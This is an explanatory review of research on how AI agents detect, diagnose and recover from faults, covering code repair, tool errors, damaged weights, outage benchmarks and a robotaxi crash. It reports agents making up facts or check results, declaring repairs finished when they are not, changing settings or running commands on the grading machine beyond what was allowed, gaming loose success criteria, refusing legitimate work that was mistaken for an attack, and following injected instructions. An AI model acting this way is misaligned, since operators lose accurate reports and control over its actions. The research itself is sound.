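Good tests make the damage easy to prevent, because software can run them after each edit and restore the old version if the new one does worse. The damage rate then falls almost to zero, and even a model that rarely finds the right repair can be of some use.

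### Can a model write its own tests?

A strong model may not need anyone to supply a check on its code, because it can write its own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes how agents write temporary tests while they work and use the printed values to see how a program behaves.

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. It examines agents repairing real bugs in public software projects. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, first ran code to reproduce the bug in 55% of its successful repairs. About half of those runs gave it useful information.

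When researchers stopped Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.2) from running the projects' code, the agents' success rate fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The models could usually find and fix the bug by reading the code. They may have seen some of these public bugs in training, but an older open model that was less likely to have seen them also solved 10% whether or not it could run the code.

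The agents' own checks also missed most of their mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the checks that the agent chose to run. Suppose an agent correctly repairs 64 bugs out of 100, as Claude Code did on one set, and all 64 repairs pass its checks. If 81% of the 36 failed repairs also pass, about 93 repairs pass in total. About 69% of those are correct, which is only slightly higher than the 64% before the checks.

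Even tests written by people can miss many faults. Of the 488 faulty programs Jha collected, 212 passed every test the model could see and failed only hidden ones. A repair loop would have stopped on those 212 and reported success.

An agent can easily invent test inputs, but knowing the correct outputs is harder. If it has misunderstood the task, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The larger test suites that Jha and Verma used avoided this problem by checking each program against a correct reference solution, but an agent facing a new failure doesn't have one.

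Some tests don't need a known answer. Compressing a file and then unpacking it should return the original, and the money leaving one account should equal the money arriving in another. Physical systems have similar rules. A spacecraft cannot be both on the ground and 40 metres above it, and checking for that contradiction would have exposed Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal. Such tests can catch an agent's misreading of a system, as long as the rule itself doesn't depend on that misreading.

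Lin and colleagues tested stronger models than those in the other studies, but developers have since released better ones. Newer models probably write better tests and make fewer mistakes. These studies don't show whether the newer models' checks catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

### When a failed attempt costs something

Mistakes are easy to recover from in code repair. Tests show whether an attempt worked, a failed attempt wastes only time and money, and software can restore the old version. An airliner in flight or a database that customers are using may have none of these advantages.

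An agent gains much less from extra attempts if it has no way to check its answers. In the example with a 30% success rate, three attempts give a 66% chance that at least one is right, but the agent still has to identify a right one. If it picks at random, its chance of being right is still 30%.

A model can do better by choosing the answer that comes up most often. On the school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's score from 77% to 88% by taking a vote among nine answers. Having copies of the model debate the answer, with the same number of responses, raised it to only 83%. Voting relies on the wrong answers differing from one another, so it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, which is likely when a failure is unlike anything in its training.

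Failed attempts can also do harm. Suppose each wrong action has a 20% chance of making the situation unrecoverable. An agent with a 30% chance of success per action then succeeds within three actions 56% of the time, and it wrecks the system 26% of the time. With free retries, it would eventually succeed. Here, its chance can never rise above

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%,

however many times it tries. If a careful diagnosis raised the chance that each action was right from 30% to 60%, the limit would rise to 88%. Fresh attempts often beat diagnosis in code repair because they are so cheap, and that advantage disappears when the agent has to try each idea on the real system.

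Undoing an action may be harder than it looks. Luan and colleagues could replay their agents' recorded steps exactly, but everything after those steps used the live web. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the agents in the original run but refused the same kind of request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

A simulator or a copy of the system can restore the ability to retry repairs without harming the real system, as it did for the Apollo 13 engineers. But the copy must have the same fault, and it may lack one that nobody foresaw.

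Some emergencies do provide feedback on whether a fix works. Haynes could see from how the wings moved that steering by thrust worked, but he couldn't test the landing in advance and had only one attempt at it.

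## Agents recovering from faults in their own operation

A language model that repairs a broken program is usually working normally itself, but an agent can also have faults of its own. Hardware faults can corrupt its model, its tools can return false results, and an early mistake can stay in its memory and mislead it at every later step. The agent then has to find the fault using the same parts that may contain it, which Remote Agent could not do when it deadlocked.

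### What an agent can observe of itself

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called a harness. The harness runs the tools, keeps the record of the conversation and determines when the agent stops. At each step it gives the model a text containing the instructions, the model's earlier messages and the results of its actions. The model can find mistakes in this text, but it has no access to the numbers that make up its network, the memory chips that store them, or anything the harness leaves out of the text.

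Information about a broken tool comes in the same text the model reads, so the agent is much more likely to notice the fault if the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put a single fault into each of about 1,300 runs of tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Some runs produced an error message because the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a request after one of its settings was renamed. In other runs, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

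The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of the runs with an error message and 59% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of the runs with no injected fault, though the test environments sometimes produced real errors. Telling the agents to check each result did not make them notice more problems.

Kraishan tested versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10 points more often, but recovered about as often as the others. More reasoning may not help when it starts from a false value that the model has no reason to doubt.

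### Two flipped bits in a model's weights

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, each stored as a string of bits. A memory fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit but not always two at once. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues therefore flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and ran the model as an agent, leaving the weight damaged throughout the run.

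The experiment compared more than 4,300 damaged runs with more than 2,400 undamaged ones, using three open models with 27 to 30 billion weights. Most of the damage had little effect. On a set of smart-home tasks, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

Of the three sets of tasks, only AgentDojo gave the agent several turns in which to recover. There, the researchers tracked malformed tool calls, which do not fit the format the tool requires, and "token storms", in which the model repeats one word or fragment until it reaches its output limit. A run counts as a recovery in the table if the agent still completed the task correctly.

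| Model | Runs with a token storm | Recovered | Runs with a malformed call | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents recovered from a malformed tool call by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened and sending a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's description, found the mismatch and rewrote the call. In both cases the agent fixed the call without knowing that a damaged weight had caused the error, and the weight remained damaged.

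Recovery rates of about 25% are better than they look, because the undamaged Qwen3.6 completed only 56% of AgentDojo's tasks in a related test. The 61.4% for Qwen3.8 seems too high for one damaged weight out of 27 billion, so some of those malformed calls may have been mistakes the model also makes when undamaged.

The zero for token storms comes from AgentDojo's stopping rule, which ends a run when a turn contains no valid action, so an agent that had a token storm never got another turn. A different harness could cut off the repetition and ask the model again. Nobody knows how often that would work, since the weight would still be damaged and the same text might set off the same storm.

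Some damaged models seemed to work normally. Rubey and colleagues ran one damaged copy of Qwen3.6 on all of AgentDojo's tasks, and it completed 58% of them, slightly more than the undamaged model. But it obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data it read 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the undamaged model. On tasks involving a chat service, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. An operator who checked only whether tasks were completed would not have noticed the problem. The researchers had picked this fault because it had already caused such a failure, and the average rate of obeying malicious instructions barely changed across all the faults.

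The harness could detect this kind of damage without any reasoning, by comparing a checksum of the model's weights (a short number calculated from all of them) with the checksum of a good copy. If the two differed, it could reload the model. This would work however the damage had affected the agent's behaviour.

### Wrong beliefs that outlast the warning

Hardware faults were rare in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Only one run went wrong in the model's own computation. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, it made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never performed. In another 10, it misread or ignored something it observed.

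These errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and took a further two-thirds of the run to cause a visible failure. In the meantime, an agent often passed its mistaken belief to another agent, which then acted on it.

In 41 runs, an agent received evidence of the mistake and never mentioned that evidence. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

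No response fully removed an error, even when an agent or a tool had flagged it. Typically, an agent noticed it was in a loop and tried a different action, but it still held the mistaken belief that caused the loop and soon began repeating itself in another way. Returning the agent to an earlier state would often have failed too, because in 56 runs the mistake was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

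These failures arose naturally, so the agents had not been prepared for them. But the runs come from collections published in 2025, and current agents may do better. Claude labeled the runs for the researchers, and people have not yet checked its labels. Where the researchers could compare Claude's labels with a decisive mistake marked by people, Claude placed the point where the error entered within one step of that mistake in 59% of runs.

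### Diagnosing an agent from its records

If an agent cannot diagnose itself, another model might be able to diagnose it from its telemetry. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on five multi-agent applications in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026). They injected ten types of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted results and messages sent to the wrong agent, and gave language models the record of each run and a list of the possible faults.

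The best of these models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 9% for random guessing. It identified both the type and the location in 22%. The other four, Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights, did worse. Every fault was on the list, and an unlisted fault would presumably have been harder to identify.

DeepSeek's accuracy varied greatly between faults. Its top three guesses included the correct fault in 24 of 25 cases where a tool had returned an error, but in only 1 of 25 where a safety check had wrongly let a request through (a bypassed guardrail), because a false approval looks the same in the record as a genuine one. It also recognised only 2 of 25 infinite loops, although each record showed the same call at least three times, a repetition that a few lines of ordinary code could have detected.

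Giving the models a normal run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults, but not with bypassed guardrails. For overlong inputs, it raised one Qwen model's identification rate by 55 percentage points. This is promising for unforeseen failures, because operators often have records of normal runs even when nobody has described the fault.

Repairing an agent's software has proved even harder than diagnosing it. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents resolved only 0.67% to 4.67% of real maintenance issues in agent systems. Stronger coding agents have come out since. In *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), a newer test of real harness bugs, several agents together fixed 24 bugs, and the best of them contributed to 18. A different agent may therefore be more useful as a second opinion than another copy of the same one.

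AgentScope, the diagnosis program described in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turns the record of a run into a graph that notes the purpose, reasoning and action of each step and links steps that depend on each other. It then checks the graph against rules for ten known types of failure. For example, one rule requires each action to match the purpose stated in the step before. The rules are written as formal logic, but a language model decides whether the action and the purpose match, so the answer can still be wrong.

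On failures that the researchers had planted, GPT-5.1 found the exact faulty step in 3% of cases when it read the whole record at once and in 31% when it used AgentScope. But on natural failures in long runs, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found the faulty step in 22% of cases, while a simpler method that judged the steps one at a time found it in 24%. AgentScope still led on these runs with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to the labels, which mark the first mistake in a run, whereas AgentScope looks for the most damaging one.

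AgentScope only diagnoses failures, and it can be slow. It took about twelve and a half minutes to analyze a 120-step record, more than three times as long as Air France 447 took to fall into the sea.

### Rolling back and trying again

A monitor outside the agent can also interrupt a run before it fails. Dubey (2026) tested two kinds in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The first is statistical. It learns what normal runs look like, including their wording and tool use, and raises an alarm when a run deviates, so it could in principle catch a failure that nobody had listed. The second applies fixed checks, such as comparing the agent's stated total with the sum of the figures its tools returned.

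In a direct comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but raised false alarms on 17% of good runs. About half the runs in this test failed. If only one run in a hundred failed, the monitor would raise about 31 false alarms for every real failure it caught. It also needs separate training for each agent. After training on a Qwen model's runs, it flagged 75% of a Llama model's good runs.

The fixed checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 good runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. But Dubey wrote the checks after looking at the agents' failures, so they covered known kinds of mistake.

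After a failed check, the harness returned the run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, reported which check had failed, and let the agent continue. Of 55 failed runs, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% when the harness rolled the run back without this information. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became incorrect.

The method could not repair a broken tool, because a retry fetched the same bad result. But it could stop the agent early and hand the problem to someone else, which ended one kind of loop after 10 steps instead of 30. Dubey tested mainly small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with some runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much less capable than the best current models.

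Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, argue that a system should identify the kind of failure before choosing a remedy. Their system, DARC, analyzes an agent's failures on practice tasks, identifies the main kind, and keeps only the remedies on a prepared list that suit it. They tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Qwen models. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, DARC raised DeepSeek's success rate from 39.6% to 90.3%.

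This gain came from combining instructions for recovery with a program that ranked the available actions and showed the model the best 12. Neither helped much alone. The diagnosis by itself did not produce the gain, since the model succeeded only 38.8% of the time when given nothing else. A wrong diagnosis also greatly reduced accuracy. On tasks with financial documents, accuracy was 94.5% with the right remedies, 80.5% with a general set, and 37.8% with remedies for the wrong kind of failure, about the same as with no help.

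DARC made one diagnosis for each family of tasks in advance, so it never had to diagnose a new kind of failure during a run. When it had several remedies, it tried the next only after the last one had failed the benchmark's own check. An agent in an emergency would rarely have such a reliable check.

In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan have the agent stop after five low progress scores in a row to work out what is causing the stall and how to fix it. The stalls arose naturally instead of coming from a list. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the method raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1%, and that of a small Qwen model from 35.1% to 75.4%.

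Most of that gain probably came from extra computation. Three other methods, including one that searches through many possible sequences of actions, came within 3 to 7 points of the new method on the Qwen model. The progress score may be more useful for unforeseen failures because it can show that something is wrong without identifying the fault, like the simple timer that would have caught Remote Agent's deadlock.

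### Changes an agent could not undo

Some agents change their own instructions, tools and settings while they run. If a change later causes trouble, the agent has to be able to remove it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that makes a change can also write a program to undo it.

Suppose the agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. An undo program that sets the limit back to 30 works only if the limit was 30 before the change. On another system it might have been 45, or there might have been no limit. The undo program therefore has to work from a record of the old setting. The researchers tested each program from many different starting conditions.

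OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made useful changes in 478 of 600 tasks, but the undo programs for 197 of them, or 41%, failed the test. The model had up to four attempts to correct each failed program using feedback from the test, but it corrected none of them.

With the same approach, the model had repaired 114 of 120 undo programs in which the researchers had planted defects from a known list. But 180 of the 197 natural failures matched nothing on that list. A high score on planted faults can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will handle natural ones.

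The main obstacle was a lack of suitable commands. For example, the language for writing undo programs had no command for deleting a file. A reference program could solve only 48 of the 197 cases with the commands available. With the missing commands added, the model corrected 180 cases. For the 48 cases that were already solvable, more precise feedback about what had not been restored raised the number of corrections from 0 to 38. Both changes also helped in a smaller test with Qwen3.8-27B.

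Saving a copy of the affected settings before each change worked better than any of this. In 300 tests where other parts of the system had changed in the meantime, restoring the copy always worked, while the written undo programs worked 243 times. When the same part had changed again, restoring the copy worked 159 times and the undo programs worked 131 times.

Neither method covers effects outside the agent's own system, and the tests excluded them. For example, restoring a saved copy of an agent's settings cannot unsend a message or reverse a payment.

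### What the best agents of late 2026 recover from

The best current agents do much better on some of these faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The agents had to read files, record an incident, write a report and check the result while the test software blocked some requests and hid the responses to others. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recorded case that could be completed. The much older GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 5 of 12 runs in which a request was never sent.

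These faults came from a prepared list, and the harness handled some of them automatically. The instructions contained the exact text of the report, so the agents did not have to work out what to write. The test therefore shows that these models can carry out a known procedure despite temporary interruptions.

Advice on how to recover sometimes made the agents do worse. In the main comparison, it lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder to continue. In the 20 runs where only the advised agent failed, the test software had injected an error with an instruction to wait one or five seconds. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, and the agent gave up. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice in 17 of 215 comparisons, always after a burst of server errors, and better in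 none. Stopping is sensible when the agent lacks permission to continue, but not when the fault will pass in a few seconds.

Agents recovered less reliably in other recent tests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents with a faulty tool recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently gave a made-up answer in 6% to 26%. Having a second model check the agents' claims against the tools' output reduced the fabrication.

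Developers are also preparing standard responses to tool errors. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent software retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance between attempts. Reported tool failures are therefore increasingly inside the design envelope. The studies of believable but wrong values, damaged weights and mistaken beliefs all used smaller or older models than GPT-6.1 Sol, so they do not show how well the best agents now handle those faults.

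Researchers can also look for failures that are not on any list. *ProbeAgent* did this with 22 combinations of models and harnesses, including GPT-5.6 and Claude models, and collected 1,244 failures. In one recurring failure, seen in GPT-5.4-nano and two GLM models, the agent kept planning a necessary action but never took it, so it received no error message.

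## Agents diagnosing outages in large computer systems

An online shop or chat app usually runs as dozens of small programs, called services, that call on one another to handle each request. When one fails, the services that depend on it fail too, so alarms often come from services that have no fault of their own. Researchers test whether agents can do the work of site reliability engineers, who keep such systems running, by breaking a working copy of a system and letting the agent investigate and repair it. These tests come closest so far to showing how a language model handles trouble on a live, complex system.

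### From alarm to repair

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a fault in a social network where one service has the wrong port, the number that tells other programs where to connect. Users see errors. An agent might handle it like this:

1. It reads the telemetry. Metrics show how many requests are failing, logs contain each program's messages, and traces follow single requests from service to service.
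2. It uses the traces to work out which services depend on which, and follows the failing requests to the service that looks up user IDs.
3. It forms a hypothesis, such as a wrong port.
4. It probes the system by reading the service's settings and trying to connect.
5. It corrects the port.
6. It watches new requests to check that the errors have stopped.

A wrong fix can spread the damage. For example, restarting a healthy database cuts off every service that uses it. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents ran an average of about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first changed the system.

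### What counts as solving an outage

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests only diagnosis. The agent searches the records of a 30-minute failure for one or two causes, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). For each cause, it must name the component, the reason it failed and the time the trouble began. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved only about 11% of the 335 cases.

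Later benchmarks let agents change a running system. *RIVA* (2026) describes one of these, AIOpsLab from Microsoft Research, which starts a set of services, sends them traffic and injects faults. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares several such tests with its own.

| Benchmark | Cases | What the agent works on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Recorded telemetry | Naming the right cause |
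| AIOpsLab | 48 | Live system | For repairs, every service is running afterwards |
| ITBench | 42 outages | Live system | For repairs, the alert has cleared |
| SREGym | 90 | Live system | Naming the cause; removing the fault and restoring service |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Live system | A lasting repair with no damage elsewhere |

A loose definition of success can reward agents that fix nothing. Clark and colleagues note that a program that just kept restarting services could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because the restarts cleared the alert. Incident-Arena uses a much stricter test, which monitors the system under traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

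Agents now do fairly well on the older live problems. SREGym includes 34 of these problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the cause in 74.5% of its runs on them and repaired the service in 71.6%.

### A slow service and an imaginary network rule

One SREGym problem involves garbage collection, in which a program stops its normal work to free memory it no longer needs. The researchers set every program in part of the system to do this far too often and limited the available computing power, so the system became slow and stayed slow.

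In one run, the agent found a gap of about 300 milliseconds in the traces between the website's front end and the service that supplies user profiles. The code that looked up the profiles finished in microseconds, so the agent correctly inferred that the delay came from somewhere else.

The agent then concluded that the delay must be in the network, although a program can also lose time to garbage collection before or after its own code runs. It reported that a rule on the profile service's network connection was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction, which would account for the 300-millisecond delay, but no such rule existed. The agent never checked the garbage collection setting or restarted the programs, and restarting them was part of the fix.

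Listing the network rules would have disproved the theory. Checking requests that didn't involve the profile service probably would have too, because the real fault also affected those. The agent may also have been guessing how a tester would slow a system down. The rule it described belongs to a tool that engineers use to simulate bad networks, and would be odd to find in a real service.

Clark and colleagues found that all their agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In another problem, the researchers had changed a database's password. One agent saw that it could reach the database but not log in, and it mentioned the password command several times, yet it still blamed a memory shortage. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly explained away contrary evidence.

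The tendency appears on more than one benchmark. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that OpenRCA's agent also tends to pick the first anomaly it detects and often doesn't examine all the files. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mistakes of six models on similar problems into 16 common types.

### Repairing a service without knowing the cause

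SREGym scores the diagnosis and the repair separately. The agents included Stratus, which its developers built for this kind of work.

| Agent and model | Named the cause | Repaired the service | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

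Stratus with Sonnet repaired the service in 89% of the runs where its diagnosis was right and 62% of those where it was wrong. Its diagnosis was wrong in 38.5% of runs, so about 24% of all runs ended in a repair after a wrong diagnosis. These made up three in ten of its successful repairs. Some came from matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. Others came from repeated attempts, since Stratus can undo a failed change and try again. It averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Retrying is a good strategy when failed attempts do little harm, as in code repair.

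An agent can diagnose an incident correctly and still choose a bad repair. In R2Act, a study cited by Fu and colleagues, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

Agents can also name the right cause without having the evidence for it. On Cloud-OpsBench, another test that Fu and colleagues cite, diagnoses were 76% accurate but scored only 38% on a measure of whether the evidence supported them. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that many correct answers on a newer version of OpenRCA were also ungrounded. Such guesses probably work best on common faults, so a high score on those is weak evidence that an agent can diagnose an unusual one.

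### The strongest models stop too early

Incident-Arena has the most recent results for strong models. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials, testing ten combinations of model and harness on 20 repairs with up to an hour for each. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% of its trials at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 44%. With so few tasks, the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

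Half of the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, the agents made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed.

In about half of the remaining 672 trials, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Sometimes a backlog of work was still draining. More often, the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent didn't clean up. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often by spoiling its own repair. In 38 trials, for example, it fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

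More reasoning helped very little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The agents needed to watch the system under traffic for long enough and leave it alone once it had recovered.

In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. In an earlier version of the test, an agent ran its own commands on the grading machine. Some models occasionally refused to work on a problem because their developers' safeguards mistook it for a cyberattack. Retrying usually solved this, but the delay would be awkward in an emergency.

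### Several faults at once

Twelve of Incident-Arena's tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent made only some of the necessary changes. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Agents passed 31% of trials with more than one fault and 48% of trials with one, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a much heavier load, injecting about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, with around six active at a time. Every two minutes the agent got a turn of up to 110 seconds. Nobody told it when a fault began, so it had to work out from the alarms how many problems there were.

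For each fault, a method could earn a third of a point for linking the fault to its alarms, a third for locating its cause and a third for repairing it. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used ordinary rules to group the alarms and called a language model once per turn. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

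Tian and colleagues also ran the same faults with nobody intervening. Compared with those runs, the worst agent increased the number of failed and slow requests by half, and the best cut it by 23%. The result depended heavily on the model. Four methods that made things worse with Kimi K2.5 made them better with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The test was unusually harsh. The software removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes whatever the agent did, and even with the fastest method, the median successful repair took about 7 minutes. Neither model is among the strongest now available. A simple agent given only five faults handled 16.7% of them from start to finish. It handled 6.7% with ten faults and none with sixty, though these runs also differed in other ways.

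Two runs with the same kind of fault show how much time an agent can lose by trying the wrong fixes. In both, a service was trying to start from a version of its software that didn't exist, and the fix was to restore the previous version. One agent did this three minutes after the fault began. Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first tried two useless changes to the settings and a patch that the system rejected. It restored the previous version only two minutes before the test removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

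### How new the faults are

Someone has to know the right answer to each problem to score it, so someone foresaw each of these faults. What matters is whether the faults were new to the agent.

Most of the failures used to test these agents were probably within their design envelope. SREGym builds its 90 problems from 47 basic faults, and many of its applications are public demonstration programs that models may have seen in training. Fu and colleagues put new faults into two public applications and blocked access to websites that host their code. But the faults, such as missing database permissions or too few connections, are familiar to engineers.

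The 13 SREGym problems unlike those in earlier benchmarks come closest to testing agents on new kinds of fault. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28% of these, compared with 61% of the problems from older benchmarks. The corresponding rates were 15% and 58% for Codex, and 18% and 64% for Stratus with Sonnet.

These problems were also harder, so the drop can't be put down to novelty alone. Several were metastable failures, which continue after whatever set them off has gone. In one, a hotel booking system received 3,000 requests a second and retried each failed request up to 30 times. A brief slowdown made requests time out, and the retries could then raise the load to

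3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts per second,

which kept the system too busy to recover. Each metastable problem combined a bad setting with a limit on computing power. The agents usually found the setting but almost never the limit, and none worked out how the two interacted.

Another of the 13 problems was a failing disk, a common fault. SREGym grades a diagnosis against nine yes-or-no criteria and requires it to meet at least seven. In nine runs, no diagnosis met more than two. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and never suggested checking the disk. Their models' training data surely covered failing disks, so the agents probably failed more because they weren't in the habit of looking beneath the application than because they lacked the knowledge.

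Agents also scored lower when Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances. Claude Code named the cause in 62.6% of runs, down from 72.6%, but repaired the service about as often as before. The repair rate for Stratus with Sonnet, however, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

All these disturbances really happened, so the telemetry was still accurate. They don't test how agents handle false telemetry, and agents in Kraishan's experiments often missed plausible but wrong values from their tools. One SREGym problem does stop a monitoring service from starting, but mainly to test whether the agent deals first with a second fault that affects users.

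An agent also needs to recognise when nothing is wrong. In ORCA-bench, a test that uses recorded telemetry, 195 of the 1,079 cases contain no fault. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model on this benchmark invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Their own test has no fault-free cases, so it never penalises an agent for repairing a healthy system.

### Human engineers and real operators

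Direct comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite one, DBA-Bench, which has 106 problems on live databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This comparison covers only databases, and the administrators may have known these faults well. Clark and colleagues say a human engineer would consider several hypotheses at once, whereas their agents fixated on one. But they didn't test any engineers on the same problems, and people also fixate.

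Amazon and Microsoft both sell agents that diagnose outages, but sales don't show how often the agents succeed. At OpenAI, agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By OpenAI's own figures, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

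OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the related job of monitoring the training of new models for problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at this without human help 79% of the time between 1 August and 18 October. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

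The 79% is the share of monitoring tasks that the agents got right, not the share of problems they caught. If training were going well in 80% of the tasks, for example, an agent that always reported no problem would be right 80% of the time without catching anything. The figure also doesn't measure repair, since the category covers only watching for problems, and it doesn't separate out faults that nobody had seen before.

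Mistakes are also easier to recover from when training a model than when running a live service. Engineers normally save copies of the model during training, so they can stop when something looks wrong, investigate for as long as they need and resume from an earlier copy. False alarms from an agent waste expensive computer time but don't cut off customers.

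## Automated systems that met unplanned trouble in service

Researchers chose the faults in those outage tests and could rebuild the system afterwards. Automated systems operating among the public have run into unplanned problems, sometimes with no person present to overrule them. Only some of these systems use language models, but all of them acted on some diagnosis of their situation, and several of the diagnoses were wrong.

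### A robotaxi that moved after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, crossed Market Street in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

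The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the findings with California's regulators (Cruise, 2024). The car could have avoided the first impact only by braking the moment she landed in its lane, which a human driver probably couldn't have done. After the impact, the car carried out a standard response to a different kind of collision. Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction that could explain this behavior.

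After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car it hit, and how severe the impact seemed. The software worked out the location of the impact from the object's last known position. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

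The car didn't need to move for that, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop.

The car industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The edge of the road is safer than the middle if another car has clipped the side of a robotaxi, but any movement is dangerous if a person is trapped underneath. Cruise's designers had prepared a suitable response to each situation, but each response was safe only if the software had identified the situation correctly.

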